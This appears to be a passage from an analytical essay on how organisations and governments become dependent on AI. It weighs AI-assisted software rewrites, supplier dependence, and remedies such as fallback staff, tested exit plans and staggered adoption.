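Companies can also use AI to escape dependence on each other. Cloudflare, which runs websites for other firms, had relied on a workaround to support Next.js, another company's framework for building sites. A Cloudflare executive called the workaround "a hack" when speaking to the research firm Forrester in *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, one engineer then used AI to rebuild 94% of the framework's functions in about a week, for about $1,100.

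All this mostly reduces the *switching cost*, which made up only 1 of the *removal cost* of 17 in the four-domain example. If rewriting became free, the removal cost would fall to 16, and a domain that left on its own would still lose 7. Cheaper software does help where links are weaker. In the example, a switching cost of 1 traps domains when each link is worth more than a third, while a switching cost of zero traps them only when each link is worth more than two thirds. Free rewriting would therefore release domains whose links are worth between those two values.

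Bun also had an unusually useful set of tests. They contained about a million checks and did not depend on the program's language, so Claude could see at once when a translation was wrong. Many government systems have no comparable tests. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* argues that a product's code is the most faithful description of what it does, because it is what users deal with. An agency that has lost track of why its software treats certain cases differently could copy the old code, errors included, but would struggle to check a replacement built from a written description. Faster programming would also have done little about the missing data and regulatory approvals that delayed the new credit scores.

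### Does the dependence loosen or move?

Rewriting with AI makes an organisation less dependent on its old software and more dependent on the AI that rewrites it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely reports that Sumner did not want to say too much about the project when they met, because US export controls had made Fable, the Claude model used for it, unavailable. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects that as AI produces more software, control over the means of producing it will become a strategic problem, creating new dependence and raising a question of sovereignty for countries such as Germany.

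Depending on AI to write software is in some respects less urgent than depending on it to make decisions. If a bank's AI model approves its loans, an outage stops lending within the hour. If AI only wrote the bank's software, an outage delays the next repair, but the software keeps running. Sumner kept the structure of the new Bun close to that of the old one partly so that the team could still maintain it. The danger grows if nobody on the staff can still read the code, because then every repair needs AI.

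A ministry could even use AI once, to write an ordinary program that then does a task without AI. The program might check incomes by fixed rules and send banks the same instant confirmations, which would make it a compatible *fallback*. This works only for tasks that people can reduce to rules. Somebody also has to check that the rules are right, as Robodebt, itself a simple program, showed.

Rewriting software with AI makes particular systems easier to leave, which weakens the case for permanence. But AI also does in days what used to take skilled people a year, which gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' premise that economies could stop needing people.

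### Remedies and what they cost

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of important decisions, requiring human oversight, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a limit in one country may only move the activity to another. They also propose AI delegates that argue on people's behalf, which might strengthen people's influence while increasing their reliance on AI.

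*Fallback staff* are the most direct protection against losing practical ability. If the ministry with two million checks a year did 10% of them by hand, it would need 125 people, who would cost $10 million a year at $80,000 each. If the ministry had to stop using AI, they could handle the most urgent cases immediately. If each of them could also train four recruits a year, the ministry would have 625 people after one year and the 1,250 it needs during the second. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the ministry loses its AI for a long time. The staff are then worth their cost if they would save at least $500 million when that happens. In the meantime, they would also catch some of the AI's mistakes by checking a sample of its files.

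*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) proposes cheaper measures, such as software that requires a person to take part in high-impact decisions and does not penalise users for rejecting its suggestions. It also asks organisations to periodically review their reliance on AI. These measures help people keep their judgement, but approving an AI's work does little to prepare them to do that work without it.

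*Tested exit plans* should cover stopping the use of AI as well as changing supplier. A bank could run one ordinary working day each quarter without AI. That is 4 days out of about 250, so the bank would lose about 1.6% of a year's benefit from AI, plus the cost of preparing. Complaints would reveal outsiders who had come to rely on the system without telling anyone. A one-day test would still miss slow effects, such as a backlog that becomes unmanageable in the third week. Like a pilot scheme in a single ministry, it also couldn't show whether working without AI would go better if the bank's partners stopped using it too. Several linked organisations would have to run a longer test together to find that out, and that would cost more.

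*Staggered adoption* would keep some domains off AI while others tried it. Schools might wait several years after ministries, so that there were still people and procedures to return to. But this would break links between domains, leaving only four of the twelve in the four-domain example when two domains use AI and two do not. If each link is worth 3 a year, the split loses 24 a year, but if each is worth a quarter, it loses only 2. Staggering therefore loses least where links are weak, which is also where lock-in is least likely. Governments could reduce the loss by requiring AI and non-AI arrangements to exchange information in the same form, so that a bank could accept a ministry's confirmation whether a person or a model had produced it. They would have to set that requirement early, before banks and schools had built their work around whatever the AI produced.
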